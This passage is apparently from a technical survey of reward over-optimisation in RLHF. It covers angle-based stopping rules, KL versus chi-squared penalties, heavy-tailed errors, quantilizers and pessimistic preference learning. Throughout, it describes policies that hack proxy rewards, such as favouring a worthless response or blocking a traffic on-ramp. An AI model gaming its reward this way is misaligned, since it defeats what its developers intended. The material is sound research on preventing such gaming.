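When a step fails the test, a developer could collect more information about the true reward and then continue. An appendix to the paper gives an algorithm for this, which assumes an oracle that takes the current proxy and angle limit and returns a better proxy with a smaller limit. Each new limit must be valid, and the limits must shrink towards zero with repeated queries.

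The algorithm chooses the direction of steepest ascent for the current proxy and applies the test. If the direction fails, it queries the oracle until the new proxy's direction passes. It then moves to the next boundary and repeats. The inner test in the pseudocode again looks misprinted, since it compares a product of policy and direction with an angle. Of the two, only the test from Theorem 1 fits the proof.

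According to the proof, the algorithm ends at the best policy because no step lowers the true return and it stops only when no direction improves the proxy. It makes finitely many queries because the polytope has finitely many faces and, once the proxy is close enough to the true reward, the two rewards' projections onto each face point in similar directions. This limit on queries can fail if several policies tie for best, because the algorithm may keep querying the oracle about differences that don't exist when the policy is already optimal. The algorithm begins with a random reward and a limit of 90°, but a random reward has an even chance of being more than 90° from the true one, so the first query should come before the first step.

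In the milder A/B/C example, training stops at the boundary, where it is still unclear only whether A or B is better. Suppose people compare the two and the new proxy gives 1 to A, 0.7 to B and 0 to C. If the oracle also guarantees that this proxy is within 15° of the true reward, the rule allows the step towards A, and the policy ends with zero regret. The rule thus shows when more feedback matters and which comparison to ask for.

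A real oracle would need people or experts who know the true reward, and it would have to certify the angle each time. Iterated RLHF is a practical counterpart that retrains the reward model on new feedback over several rounds, but it doesn't certify the angle. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulates this process with a known "gold-standard" reward. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but the gains began to level off after three rounds and over-optimisation never disappeared. Restarting each round from the base policy was the most robust choice, though it left less flexibility in optimisation. The oracle algorithm, in contrast, always continues from where it stopped.

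### Does the rule stop too early to be useful?

If a video-game character earns a point for every step to the right, a little training makes it more likely to reach the first pit and fall in than if it pressed buttons at random. More training teaches it to jump over the pit. If the true reward were for falling into pits, the true reward would rise at first and then fall. A stopping rule that had to prevent this fall for every possible true reward that rises at first would have to end training before the character learned to jump.

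Theorem 1 covers only rewards within an angle θ of the proxy, so a small θ excludes a reward for pits alone. But a reward for moving right with a modest bonus for pits may well be within 30° of the proxy, and the stopping rule has to keep that reward from decreasing too.

How much reward early stopping gives up depends on the number of possible responses. For example, a prompt might have a very large number of them, with proxy rewards spread evenly from 0 to 1 and equal starting probabilities. Steepest ascent removes the worst responses first. When only the best fraction q remains, the proxy return rises at q^1.5 times its initial rate, so training stops when q^1.5 falls below sin θ.

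| θ | Share of responses still in use | Average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 63% | 0.79 |
| 10° | 31% | 0.90 |
| 1° | 7% | 0.98 |

Nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish, so a language model that still used the best 7% of them would be worthless.

RLHF avoids that starting point by beginning with a reference policy that already writes sensible text, but the rule can then block every move from that policy. Suppose there are a million responses with evenly spread rewards and the policy uses only 1,000 of them. Any probability that moves has to come from those 1,000, so moving a total probability T takes a distance of at least T/√1,000 and raises the proxy return by at most T. The gain per unit of distance is therefore at most √1,000, or about 32, while the projected proxy has length √(1,000,000/12), or about 289. The ratio is at most 0.11, so the rule blocks every move unless θ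 is below about 6.3°. A policy that gives the other responses tiny positive probabilities can take only tiny steps before it reaches nearly the same limit.

A real language model has far more possible responses, so the necessary angle is too small for anyone to establish. The objection therefore holds for language models, unless someone replaces the angle with a measure that gives less weight to responses nobody would write. The experiments suggest the objection is weaker in small environments, since the median loss in random environments was close to zero.

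The rule also tends to stop at policies that still choose at random among several actions, because reaching a boundary may remove only one of them. Its guarantee covers the average true return over those choices, so individual outputs can still be bad.

### What if the angle is unknown or wrong?

Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ either from the learning algorithm and the amount of training data or directly, by having experts evaluate the true reward. They acknowledge that setting θ too low can be as bad as having no stopping rule. Setting it too high keeps the guarantee but stops training earlier.

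A small underestimate of θ can let training continue after the true return starts to fall. In the milder example, θ is 21.8°, but a developer who believed it was at most 10° would use a threshold of 0.130. The second piece gains 0.141 per unit of movement, which is above the threshold, so training would continue to B and the true return would fall from 0.889 to 0.8.

In the original A/B/C example, where the proxy overrates the worthless response C, the projected angle is 139°, and no setting of the stopping rule covers an angle above 90°. The correlation under the reference policy, however, corresponds to only about 21°. If a developer scores samples from the reference policy and uses 21° as the limit, steepest ascent starts by moving probability from B to C. The rule allows this because the direction matches the projected proxy exactly, and the true return falls from 0.899 to 0.5. Replacing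 A with C then gains 0.141 per unit of movement, above the threshold of 0.101, so the policy ends up always choosing C, with a true return of 0, the same as with no stopping rule.

More samples from the reference policy would fix this only if they included enough of C. To estimate the projected angle itself, people would have to score text that no sensible policy produces.

### Methods that replace the angle

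The closest later work measures the gap between the rewards under the reference policy. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy with the best worst-case return over all rewards that have a given correlation ρ with the proxy. With both rewards scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy, the worst-case improvement over that policy is

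ρ · a − √(1−ρ²) · b.

Here a is the policy's proxy return, and b measures how much the policy differs from the reference policy in ways that don't contribute to that return. If ρ = cos θ, this is the expression behind Proposition 4, except that a given change in probability counts as a larger move when it affects something rare under the reference policy. In the A/B/C example, shifting probability to C counts as a very large move.

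The method also scales better, because it estimates probability ratios with a neural network instead of computing the projection. Liu and colleagues tested it on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring and a tomato-watering game, and on an RLHF task in which a small language model supplied the proxy reward and a much larger one supplied the true reward. It achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier method by Laidlaw and colleagues, which penalises distance from the reference policy.

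Someone still has to choose ρ, however, and Liu and colleagues say that no principled way to do so exists. They picked the value with the best worst-case results from a list. For RLHF this was 0.4 (an angle of 66°). Their guarantee also covers only behaviour that the reference policy sometimes produces. When a trained policy produced other behaviour, they left those trajectories out of the worst-case scores.

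Another approach is to detect the fall directly. *EvalStop* (2026) uses scores on downstream evaluations to decide when to stop RLHF runs. In a simulated mix of healthy and reward-hacking runs, 98% of the runs it flagged were over-optimising, and it stopped only 1.5% of the healthy ones. The method doesn't require the angle between the proxy and true rewards, but no theorem supports it, and the paper leaves tests on real training runs to future work. It also depends on evaluations that track the true reward closely enough to reveal a fall, and these may not exist when the proxy's errors are subtle.

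Changing the proxy can prevent the fall in true reward without stopping training. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies language models trained on two rewards, such as one for correct answers and one for short answers. In its simplest model, one action usually earns the first reward, another always earns the second, and a third earns nothing. The true reward puts 90% of its weight on correctness. Exact calculations for several training methods, including GRPO, a widely used algorithm for language models, show that the true return first rises and then falls as the policy switches to the second reward, which is easier to earn.

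Adding the two rewards gives a proxy about 52° from the true reward. Steepest ascent from their starting policy would first remove the useless action, raising the true return from 0.38 to 0.62, and then replace correct answers with short ones until the true return fell to 0.19. The stopping rule, given the right angle, would halt at 0.62. Li and colleagues instead give credit for brevity only when the answer is correct, so continued training favours the correct action, with a true return of 0.83. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, solved 58% of problems within four attempts when trained this way and 22% when trained on the simple sum. The fix requires knowing which of the two rewards to trust. To decide, Li and colleagues train briefly on each one alone and choose the one that changes the policy less.

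*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more general reason to expect a useful stopping point. It proves that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, for any amount of information, some proxy improves on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. However, the result does not give a way to find that limit during training.

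## Does staying close to the reference policy guarantee improvement?

Closeness alone doesn't guarantee improvement. If large reward errors are rare enough, a KL penalty limits how much the proxy's errors can affect training, but that limit can be larger than the gain in proxy reward. A chi-squared divergence penalty comes with a test, and any policy that passes it has a higher true return than the reference. To apply the test, a developer must know how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward under the reference policy.

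### The KL penalty in the A/B/C example

In the A/B/C example, where the proxy overrates the worthless response C, the exact solution for a KL penalty of weight β gives the following policies:

| β | A | B | C | KL | Chi-squared | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0.899 |
| 0.1 | 87.0% | 11.7% | 1.3% | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.964 |
| 0.05 | 88.7% | 1.6% | 9.7% | 0.90 | 9.95 | 0.900 |
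| 0.02 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 6.66 | 955 | 0.022 |

As β falls, the policy first shifts probability from B to A, which raises the true return to a peak of about 0.964 at β = 0.09. C starts out 500 times rarer than A, but its probability relative to A grows by a factor of exp(0.2/β), which is 7 at β = 0.1 and 22,000 at β = 0.02. Below about β = 0.05, the policy is worse than the reference.

So the same penalty helps or harms depending on its weight, and the proxy return doesn't distinguish the two cases, because it keeps rising as the weight falls. A low KL divergence doesn't rule out disaster either, since a policy that always picks C has a KL divergence from the reference policy of only ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

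### When KL limits the damage

Let X = r̂ − r be the proxy's error. When training moves the policy away from the reference, the gain in proxy return equals the gain in true return plus the rise in the average error. So the true return improves whenever the average error rises by less than the proxy return does.

Bounding that rise requires an assumption about large errors. Let m be the average of X under the reference policy. X is sub-Gaussian with scale σ if, for every number λ, the average of exp(λ(X − m)) under that policy is at most exp(λ²σ²/2). Roughly, this means large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

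The formula for the KL-penalised optimum does most of the work. Suppose λ(X − m) were the reward and β were 1. Substituting the optimal policy into its own objective shows that the highest achievable value is the logarithm of the average of exp(λ(X − m)) under the reference policy. By assumption, this is at most λ²σ²/2. No policy can do better than the optimum, so for every policy

λ · (rise in average error) − KL ≤ λ²σ²/2.

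Rearranging gives a limit of KL/λ + λσ²/2 on the rise. The limit is smallest at λ = √(2·KL)/σ, where it becomes

rise in average error ≤ σ√(2·KL).

The true return improves if the proxy gain exceeds σ√(2·KL). If the proxy reward is normally distributed under the reference policy with standard deviation s, the KL-penalised optimum has a proxy gain of exactly s√(2·KL). The true return then improves at every penalty weight if σ is smaller than s.

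Every bounded error is sub-Gaussian, with σ no larger than half its range, so the inequality always holds for a finite set of responses. But one large error on a rare response can make σ large. In the A/B/C example, the smallest valid σ is about 0.32 for this reason. At β = 0.1, the average error rises by only 0.014, which is less than the proxy gain of 0.079, so the policy improves. The inequality is too loose to confirm this, because it allows a rise of up to 0.27. At β = 0.02, where the policy has already become worse, the bound is accurate for this proxy, with a limit of 1.18 and an actual rise of 1.17.

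### What happens with heavy-tailed errors

A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that a KL penalty does not limit the proxy return for such rewards. For any proxy return and any KL divergence above zero, some policy achieves that return while staying within that divergence of the reference policy.

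The proof builds such a policy by making extreme scores slightly more common. If the error under the reference policy exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, an error above 1,000 occurs once in a billion responses. A policy that produces such errors 1% of the time raises the average error by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15. A policy that instead produces errors above a million once in 100,000 responses also raises the average by about 15, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003. If the error were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, a rise of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112.5.

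If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with near-zero KL divergence from the reference policy earns almost the same average true reward as the reference. "Catastrophic" here means that the proxy return can grow without limit while the policy is no better than the reference, not that the policy becomes much worse.

The result carries over to language models because nothing random happens between tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text. Any reweighting of finished texts can therefore be produced by some rule for choosing tokens. The theorem allows the error to depend on the true reward, but it requires a reward with no upper limit. With finitely many possible texts, rewards can't be strictly heavy-tailed, so Kwa and colleagues count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

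Training might not find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy return and the KL divergence both keep growing when β is fixed, in which case the true return may grow too. They are more worried about training that adjusts β to hold the KL divergence at a target. Suppose a policy can change the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the proxy, and how extreme each exploit is. Once exploits supply most of the proxy return, the easiest way to make them more extreme while staying at the KL target is to let ordinary quality fall back to the reference level.

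Bounding the reward removes its heavy tail, but may introduce a new error if the true reward is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits are clipped to a fixed range, so it has no incentive to seek gains or avoid losses beyond that range. Ordinary reward hacking can also still occur with a bounded reward, as it does in the A/B/C example, where every reward lies between 0 and 1.2.

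### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked roughly normally distributed for Pythia on random tokens and for Starling on Llama's texts, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the results on Llama's texts, since no developer would start RLHF from a policy that writes random tokens.

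Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with an optimisation method designed to find jailbreaks. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35, yet raise the average reward by less than 0.03. A policy with the same divergence could draw all its responses from the highest-scoring 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it doesn't rule out a heavier tail elsewhere.

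These tests measured the tails of the reward rather than the tails of its error. The two could differ if large errors cancelled large true rewards, though Kwa and colleagues consider that unlikely in practice. Both models are also small by current standards, and the result may not hold for newer ones.

### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward under the reference policy, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true return of the KL-penalised optimum grows without limit as β shrinks to zero. The optimum multiplies each probability by exp(r̂/β), which equals exp(r/β) · exp(X/β). Because the error is independent of the true reward, the factor exp(X/β) does not affect how the true reward is distributed. The policy therefore has exactly the true return it would have had if the developer had optimised the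 true reward with the same β.

This argument requires tails lighter than every exponential, such as those of a normal distribution. The paper's definition of light tails also includes exponential tails, but with those the objective has no maximum once β is small enough, so the theorem as stated is slightly too broad.

Independence is the more serious restriction. The A/B/C example has bounded errors, and its true return still collapses because the only error falls on the worst response. Even an error that averages zero at every level of true reward can hold the true return back. In an example by Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is normal with standard deviation 1, and the proxy adds noise with standard deviation 2 only when the true reward is between −1 and 1. Almost all very high scores then come from responses in that range with lucky noise. Among responses that score above a threshold,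 the average true reward therefore tends to 1 as the threshold rises, whereas with independent noise it would grow without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but responses with a true reward near 1 need the least luck to pass a high threshold, so they come to dominate.)

Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between the error and the true reward explains why researchers have measured over-optimisation in RLHF even though the reward models they tested appear light-tailed. They conclude that the KL penalty can't by itself explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

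### A guarantee from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues replace assumptions about tails with a single number, the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. First standardise both rewards, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under that policy. The standardised proxy then splits into two parts:

proxy = r · (true reward) + remainder.

Under the reference policy, the remainder has mean 0 and variance 1 − r², and is uncorrelated with the true reward. For another policy π, let a be the gain in standardised proxy return and g the gain in standardised true return. Then a equals r · g plus the average of the remainder under π.

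The remainder's average could be anything if π concentrates on a few responses, so the proof limits it by how far π has moved. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Σ π(y)²/π₀(y) − 1,

or the average under π of the probability ratio π/π₀, minus 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder's average is at most √((1−r²)·χ²). Therefore

g ≥ [a − √((1−r²)·χ²)] / r.

The true return is sure to improve if the standardised proxy gain exceeds √((1−r²)·χ²). Laidlaw and colleagues show that the guaranteed standardised gain in true return can't exceed √χ² · (1−√(1−r²))/r. This limit shrinks towards zero as r does, so a less accurate proxy doesn't guarantee more improvement, despite the factor 1/r in the bound.

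In the A/B/C example, r is 0.932. At β = 0.1, the standardised proxy gain is 0.78, above the threshold of 0.31, so the policy passes. In the original units, the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.053, and the actual gain is 0.064. At β = 0.02, the proxy gain is 2.9, below the threshold of 11.2, so the policy correctly fails.

This guarantees improvement over the reference, and it also bounds the policy's regret if the reference's regret is known. In the example, the reference policy has a regret of 0.1008, so the policy at β = 0.1 has a regret of at most 0.1008 − 0.053, or about 0.047. Its actual regret is 0.036.

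### Optimising the bound directly

A developer can maximise the bound directly instead of testing finished policies. The objective is then the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is √(1−r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy. In the example, λ is 0.036, and the policy that maximises this objective picks A about 99.2% of the time and C about 0.8%. Its true return is 0.992, higher than any KL penalty achieves here.

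The difference comes from how the two divergences weight rare responses. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself. A policy that always chooses C has a KL divergence of 6.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 999. For the same reason, keeping the chi-squared divergence small also protects against many heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier example with tail probability 1/x³, the constructed policies have KL divergences of 0.15 and 0.0003, but chi-squared divergences of about 100,000 and 100 million. Because the error in this example has a finite variance, no policy with a small chi-squared divergence can raise the average error by much.

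The developer still needs to know r. Setting it too low is safe because it only strengthens the penalty, but setting it too high removes protection. For example, if a sample misses C, the measured correlation is 1, so λ is 0 and the developer gets a policy that always picks C.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a reward model with a mean squared error of at most ε times the variance of the true reward has a correlation of at least 1 − ε. This links the correlation to ordinary prediction accuracy, but it doesn't help with responses missing from the test data.

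### Can the guarantee always be positive?

Laidlaw and colleagues also show that, for any r between 0 and 1, there are problems where some policy improves both rewards but no policy gets a positive bound. They therefore rely on experiments to show that the bound is useful.

Their counterexamples depend on reward differences that no policy can influence. These examples have several starting states, which correspond to prompts in RLHF. In some of these states the agent has no real choice, but the proxy and the true reward score those states differently. These differences lower the correlation without affecting any decision.

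For single responses, a simple remedy is to subtract from each reward its average for that prompt under the reference policy before computing r. Subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't affect regret, and in the counterexamples it raises the correlation to 1.

After this step, some policy has a positive bound whenever r is positive. Multiplying each reference probability by 1 + cz gives such a policy, where z is the standardised proxy reward and c is a positive constant small enough to keep every probability positive. The standardised proxy gain is then c and χ² is c², so the bound is c(1 − √(1−r²))/r. The guaranteed improvement depends on how large c can be and how close r is to 1.

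### Why agents need occupancy measures

When an agent acts over many steps, small changes in its choices can lead to very different states. In Laidlaw and colleagues' glucose simulation, an agent gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and the proxy rewards it for saving money. A policy that usually gives slightly less insulin than the reference looks similar to it at each step, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compute the chi-squared divergence between the policies' occupancy measures, which reflect that drift.

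They also prove that the usual alternative, penalising divergence between action probabilities, can't provide the same guarantee. For any r below 1, any standard divergence of this kind, and any increasing penalty on its average per step, there is a problem where a policy scores better than the reference on the penalised objective but has a lower true return.

The construction has a good state and a bad state that the proxy ranks in the wrong order, along with others it ranks correctly. The reference policy moves from the good state to the bad one with probability 1 − γ per step, and the new policy doubles this. At γ = 0.99, the chance rises from 1% to 2%. The good state's share of the discounted time spent in these two states falls from a half to about a third. As γ approaches 1, the change in action probabilities approaches zero, but the good state's share still falls by about the same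 amount.

This result depends on averaging over steps. The discounted sum of the per-step KL divergences is at least as large as the KL divergence between the two occupancy measures, so a penalty on the sum would reflect the shift.

For a chatbot that writes one response per prompt, the two kinds of divergence are identical when the whole response is a single action. If each token is an action, the equality still holds for the discounted sum of KL divergences, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. The equality generally fails for agents that use tools or talk with users over several turns.

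### How the penalties performed

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in settings where they knew the true reward or had a stand-in for it:

- In traffic control, the true reward is a short average commute and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, a car stops on the on-ramp for good, so that traffic on the motorway can keep moving fast.
- In pandemic control, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out political costs.
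- In glucose control, the true reward measures the patient's health risk and the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin.
- In RLHF, a reward model with 70 million parameters is the proxy for one with 8 billion, and the policy has 1.4 billion parameters.

The table gives the median true return over five runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher is better.

| Setting | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
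|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tried |

Policies trained without a penalty did worse than the reference policy in every environment. In the traffic and glucose environments, the chi-squared penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. In pandemic control, it closed only 11%, and a KL penalty on how often the agent visits each state did better, with a return of −10.24.

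In RLHF the two penalties reached similar peaks, but chi-squared was easier to tune. Five of the nine chi-squared weights that Laidlaw and colleagues tried beat the reference, compared with two of nine for KL. They had GPT-4o mini compare responses from the trained policies and the reference. With the best chi-squared weight, the trained policy won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in every run. With the best KL weight, the policy from one run won only 12%, which suggests that it had exploited the proxy.

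These figures are optimistic for every penalty, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose each weight by looking at the true return, which a developer who doesn't know the true reward can't do. The best weights also don't follow the theory closely. In pandemic control, the best weight for chi-squared on occupancy was 0.02 times the proxy's standard deviation, but the formula for λ gives that weight only if the correlation is about 0.9998. In RLHF, Laidlaw and colleagues penalised χ² rather than its square root, so the formula doesn't directly apply. The experiments support chi-squared penalties as a practical method more than they confirm the guarantee.

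### Planning for the worst correlated reward

The bound by Laidlaw and colleagues isn't the best possible for a given r. The worst-case formula from Liu and colleagues in the previous section is exact. Written in terms of χ², it guarantees a standardised true gain of at least

r · a − √(1−r²) · √(χ² − a²).

The improvement comes from subtracting a² from χ². Part of the policy's movement away from the reference produced the proxy gain, and the new formula doesn't also count that part as a risk.

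The new formula is positive in the same cases as the old one. If a is positive, squaring both sides of either condition gives a² > (1−r²)·χ². So Liu and colleagues' formula doesn't certify any more policies as improvements, but it gives a more accurate figure for the improvement and may favour a different policy.

In the A/B/C example, the actual true reward is the worst case. The formula gives a gain of 0.064 at β = 0.1 and a loss of 0.877 at β = 0.02, and both match the actual changes. With three responses, only two true rewards have a correlation of 0.932 with the proxy, ignoring scale and constant shifts. One is the actual true reward, and under the other, C is by far the best response. Because both have the same correlation with the proxy, a cautious developer has to assume that C is bad.

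Neither bound covers behaviour that the reference policy never produces, so an algorithm must recognise and avoid it. Both groups use the neural network that estimates probability ratios to do this. Liu and colleagues found that the earlier method trained this network too little, so its policies still visited situations that the reference policy never did. Training the network more thoroughly, with no other change, reduced those visits and improved worst-case returns. In RLHF, their method also had a better worst case than an ensemble of reward models.

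Planning for every correlated reward can be too cautious, since many of those rewards are implausible. Liu and colleagues therefore also consider a version limited to rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as speed and acceleration in traffic, so the agent has to guard only against different weights. This version did best when the worst-case reward had that form, but it lost its advantage when the true reward depended on features missing from the proxy. The general version's performance hardly dropped in that case.

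### Quantilizers

Another way to stay close to the reference is to limit probability ratios directly. A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in a 2016 paper, ranks responses by proxy reward and samples from the reference policy's top fraction q. If q is 0.1, it chooses at random from the highest-scoring tenth of what the reference policy would produce.

A quantilizer restricts the reference policy to a fraction q of its probability, which multiplies the probability of any response by at most 1/q. So if a cost is never negative, its expected value under the quantilizer is at most 1/q times its expected value under the reference policy. This guarantee requires no assumptions about the proxy, the tails of its error or its correlation with the true reward. If the reference policy writes a disastrous response once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in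 10,000.

Regret is a cost of this kind, because each response falls short of the best one by zero or more. The quantilizer's regret is therefore at most 1/q times the reference policy's. This alone can't guarantee improvement, since the limit is always at least as large as the reference's own regret. In the A/B/C example, the results are as follows:

| q | Share of C | True return | Regret | Limit on regret |
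|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 | 1 | 100.8 |

At q = 0.5, the quantilizer does better than every KL-penalised policy because it discards B completely while only doubling the probability of C. It becomes worse than the reference once q falls below about 0.0099. The regret bound is far too loose to locate that point because it assumes all the reference policy's regret comes from the responses the proxy ranks highest.

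The theorems on heavy tails also apply to quantilizers, because sampling from the top fraction q means keeping only responses above some proxy score. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, the average true reward of those responses tends towards the reference average as the threshold rises, so a very small q gives almost no improvement over the reference policy.

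Best-of-N sampling has a similar guarantee. A response can be chosen only if it appears among the N samples, and the probability of that is at most N times its reference probability. Choosing the best of 16 responses therefore multiplies the expected loss by at most 16, however bad the proxy is.

An agent has to apply the fraction q to whole trajectories. If it instead samples from the top half of its actions at each step, the limit on expected harm doubles with every step, so after 20 steps the guarantee is useless for all but the rarest disasters.

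## What can pessimism guarantee when the reward is learned from preferences?

Pessimism means choosing a policy by a lower estimate of its reward. The chosen policy can be close to the best one that the comparisons cover, even if the fitted reward badly overrates responses that the comparisons hardly cover. With n comparisons, the regret bounds shrink in proportion to 1/√n, but their constants grow exponentially with the range of rewards. The theorems also assume that people choose according to a known formula and that the reward model can represent the true reward.

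### What comparisons reveal about a reward

Comparisons reveal only differences in reward, and under the Bradley–Terry model they reveal small differences much more precisely than large ones. At a difference of 6, the better response is preferred 99.75% of the time, and an error of 0.001 in that probability changes the inferred difference by about 0.4. When the two responses are equally good, the same error changes it by only 0.004.

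If p is the probability that one response beats another, a small error in p produces an error in the reward difference that is 1/(p(1−p)) times as large. This factor, the source of the exponential constants in the bounds, is 4 for an even match and about 405 at a reward difference of 6. Measuring the reward difference with a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 400 comparisons in the first case and about 40,000 in the second.

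### Why the highest fitted reward can be a bad choice

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse the standard estimator for a linear reward. Each response has d known features, such as the numbers in a language model's last hidden layer, and its reward is a weighted sum of them. The estimator picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable. With probability at least 1−δ, the root-mean-square error in reward differences over the compared pairs is at most a constant times

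(1/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

plus a small correction that depends on how one treats features the data don't cover. Here γ is the smallest value of p(1−p) that the allowed rewards permit. The lemma calculates γ from the largest single reward, but its proof needs the largest difference between two rewards, which can be twice as large. If rewards run from −3 to 3, 1/γ is about 22 by the statement and 405 by the proof.

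Zhu and colleagues prove that the estimator also converges when developers split rankings into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, though fitting whole rankings gives a smaller error when there are many rankings.

A fitted reward can have low error on the compared pairs and still be unsafe to maximise. Zhu and colleagues construct a four-action problem in which maximising the fitted reward gives an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. On the same problem, the regret of a pessimistic policy shrinks as 1/√n.

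One unlucky comparison can cause such a failure. In the A/B/C example, where C is worthless and rare, suppose the data contain only one comparison with C, against A. C has a 27% chance of winning it. If C wins, raising its reward always makes the observed choices more probable, so the estimator sets that reward as high as the model allows, and the policy always picks C. More comparisons with C would correct this, so the failure can last only if they stay rare as the dataset grows. For some of a language model's possible responses, they always will.

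### Choosing by the lowest plausible reward

The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues starts with a confidence set of all the weights within the error bound of the estimate. It scores each policy by the lowest return that any weights in the set give it, and picks the policy with the highest score.

A simpler rule, which subtracts 1/√n from the fitted reward of a response scored n times, shows the effect. Suppose people have scored 1,000 responses from the reference policy, of which 500 are A, 499 are B and one is C, and the fitted rewards are the proxy's 1, 0.8 and 1.2. The subtraction leaves A at about 0.96, B at 0.76 and C at 0.2, so the pessimistic policy picks A and has no regret.

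The general proof takes one line. Let L(π) be a lower estimate that never exceeds the true return J(π), and let π̂ be the policy with the highest lower estimate. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − L(π̂) ≤ J(π*) − L(π*).

The regret is at most the gap between the best policy's true value and its lower estimate. Poor data coverage of the other policies doesn't weaken this bound, because it only lowers their estimates.

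In the example, C's lower estimate of 0.2 is still above its true reward of 0, so the margin of 1/√count was too small for the proof to apply. The rule worked anyway because C's lower estimate only had to fall below A's. When there are many rare responses, some of their estimated rewards will be far above their true rewards by chance, so the theorems use margins that grow with the number of features or candidate reward functions.

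When rewards are learned from comparisons, a lower estimate of a reward makes sense only relative to a baseline. Among 1,000 comparisons between pairs from the reference policy, about 499 would compare A with B, and about two would compare C with another response. With A as the baseline, the margin for C is about 1/√2, or 0.71, so C scores 0.2 − 0.71 = −0.51, B scores about −0.24 and A scores 0, and the policy picks A. With C as the baseline, C scores 0 and A scores −0.2 − 0.71 = −0.91, so the same rule picks C. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data as the baseline, which works here.

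Their regret bound depends on the baseline too. Up to a constant, it is the estimation error above multiplied by a coefficient that is large when the comparisons provide little information about the difference between the best policy and the baseline. They also prove that no method can improve on the rate √(d/n) or on the bound's growth with this coefficient. However, their lower bound does not contain 1/γ, so the two bounds match only if the range of rewards is fixed.

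### How a supervised loss can act as an adversary

When the reward is a neural network, searching a confidence set for the worst reward is impractical. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the edge of the set with a price. For each policy π, an adversary picks the reward function that minimises

η · [return of π − return of a baseline policy − β · KL] + (average loss in predicting the labellers' choices).

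The method then picks the policy that maximizes this minimum. The adversary can lower the reward of a well-covered response only by predicting the choices badly, but it can lower the reward of a response like C and still predict the choices almost as well.

If rewards lie between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1−δ the method's regret relative to any policy π is at most

[√6 · (1+e^R)² · (K²+1) · √log(M/δ) + 4 · KL(π ‖ π₀)] / (4√n).

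Here M is the number of functions needed to approximate every reward the model can represent. K is the coverage coefficient that Zhan and colleagues introduced for reward differences, and it depends on π but not on the trained policy. The theorem sets β to 1/√n and shrinks η at the same rate.

The constants matter more than the rate. With K = 1 and log(M/δ) = 10, limiting regret to 10% of the reward range takes about 290,000 comparisons if R = 1 and about 1.1 trillion if R = 6. That value of log(M/δ) corresponds to only about 1,100 candidate reward functions at 95% confidence.

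The practical version is based on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which avoids a separate reward model by inverting the formula for the KL-penalised optimum to express the reward in terms of the policy. Any policy π is optimal for the reward β · log(π/π₀), up to a constant for each prompt, and DPO fits this implied reward to the comparisons.

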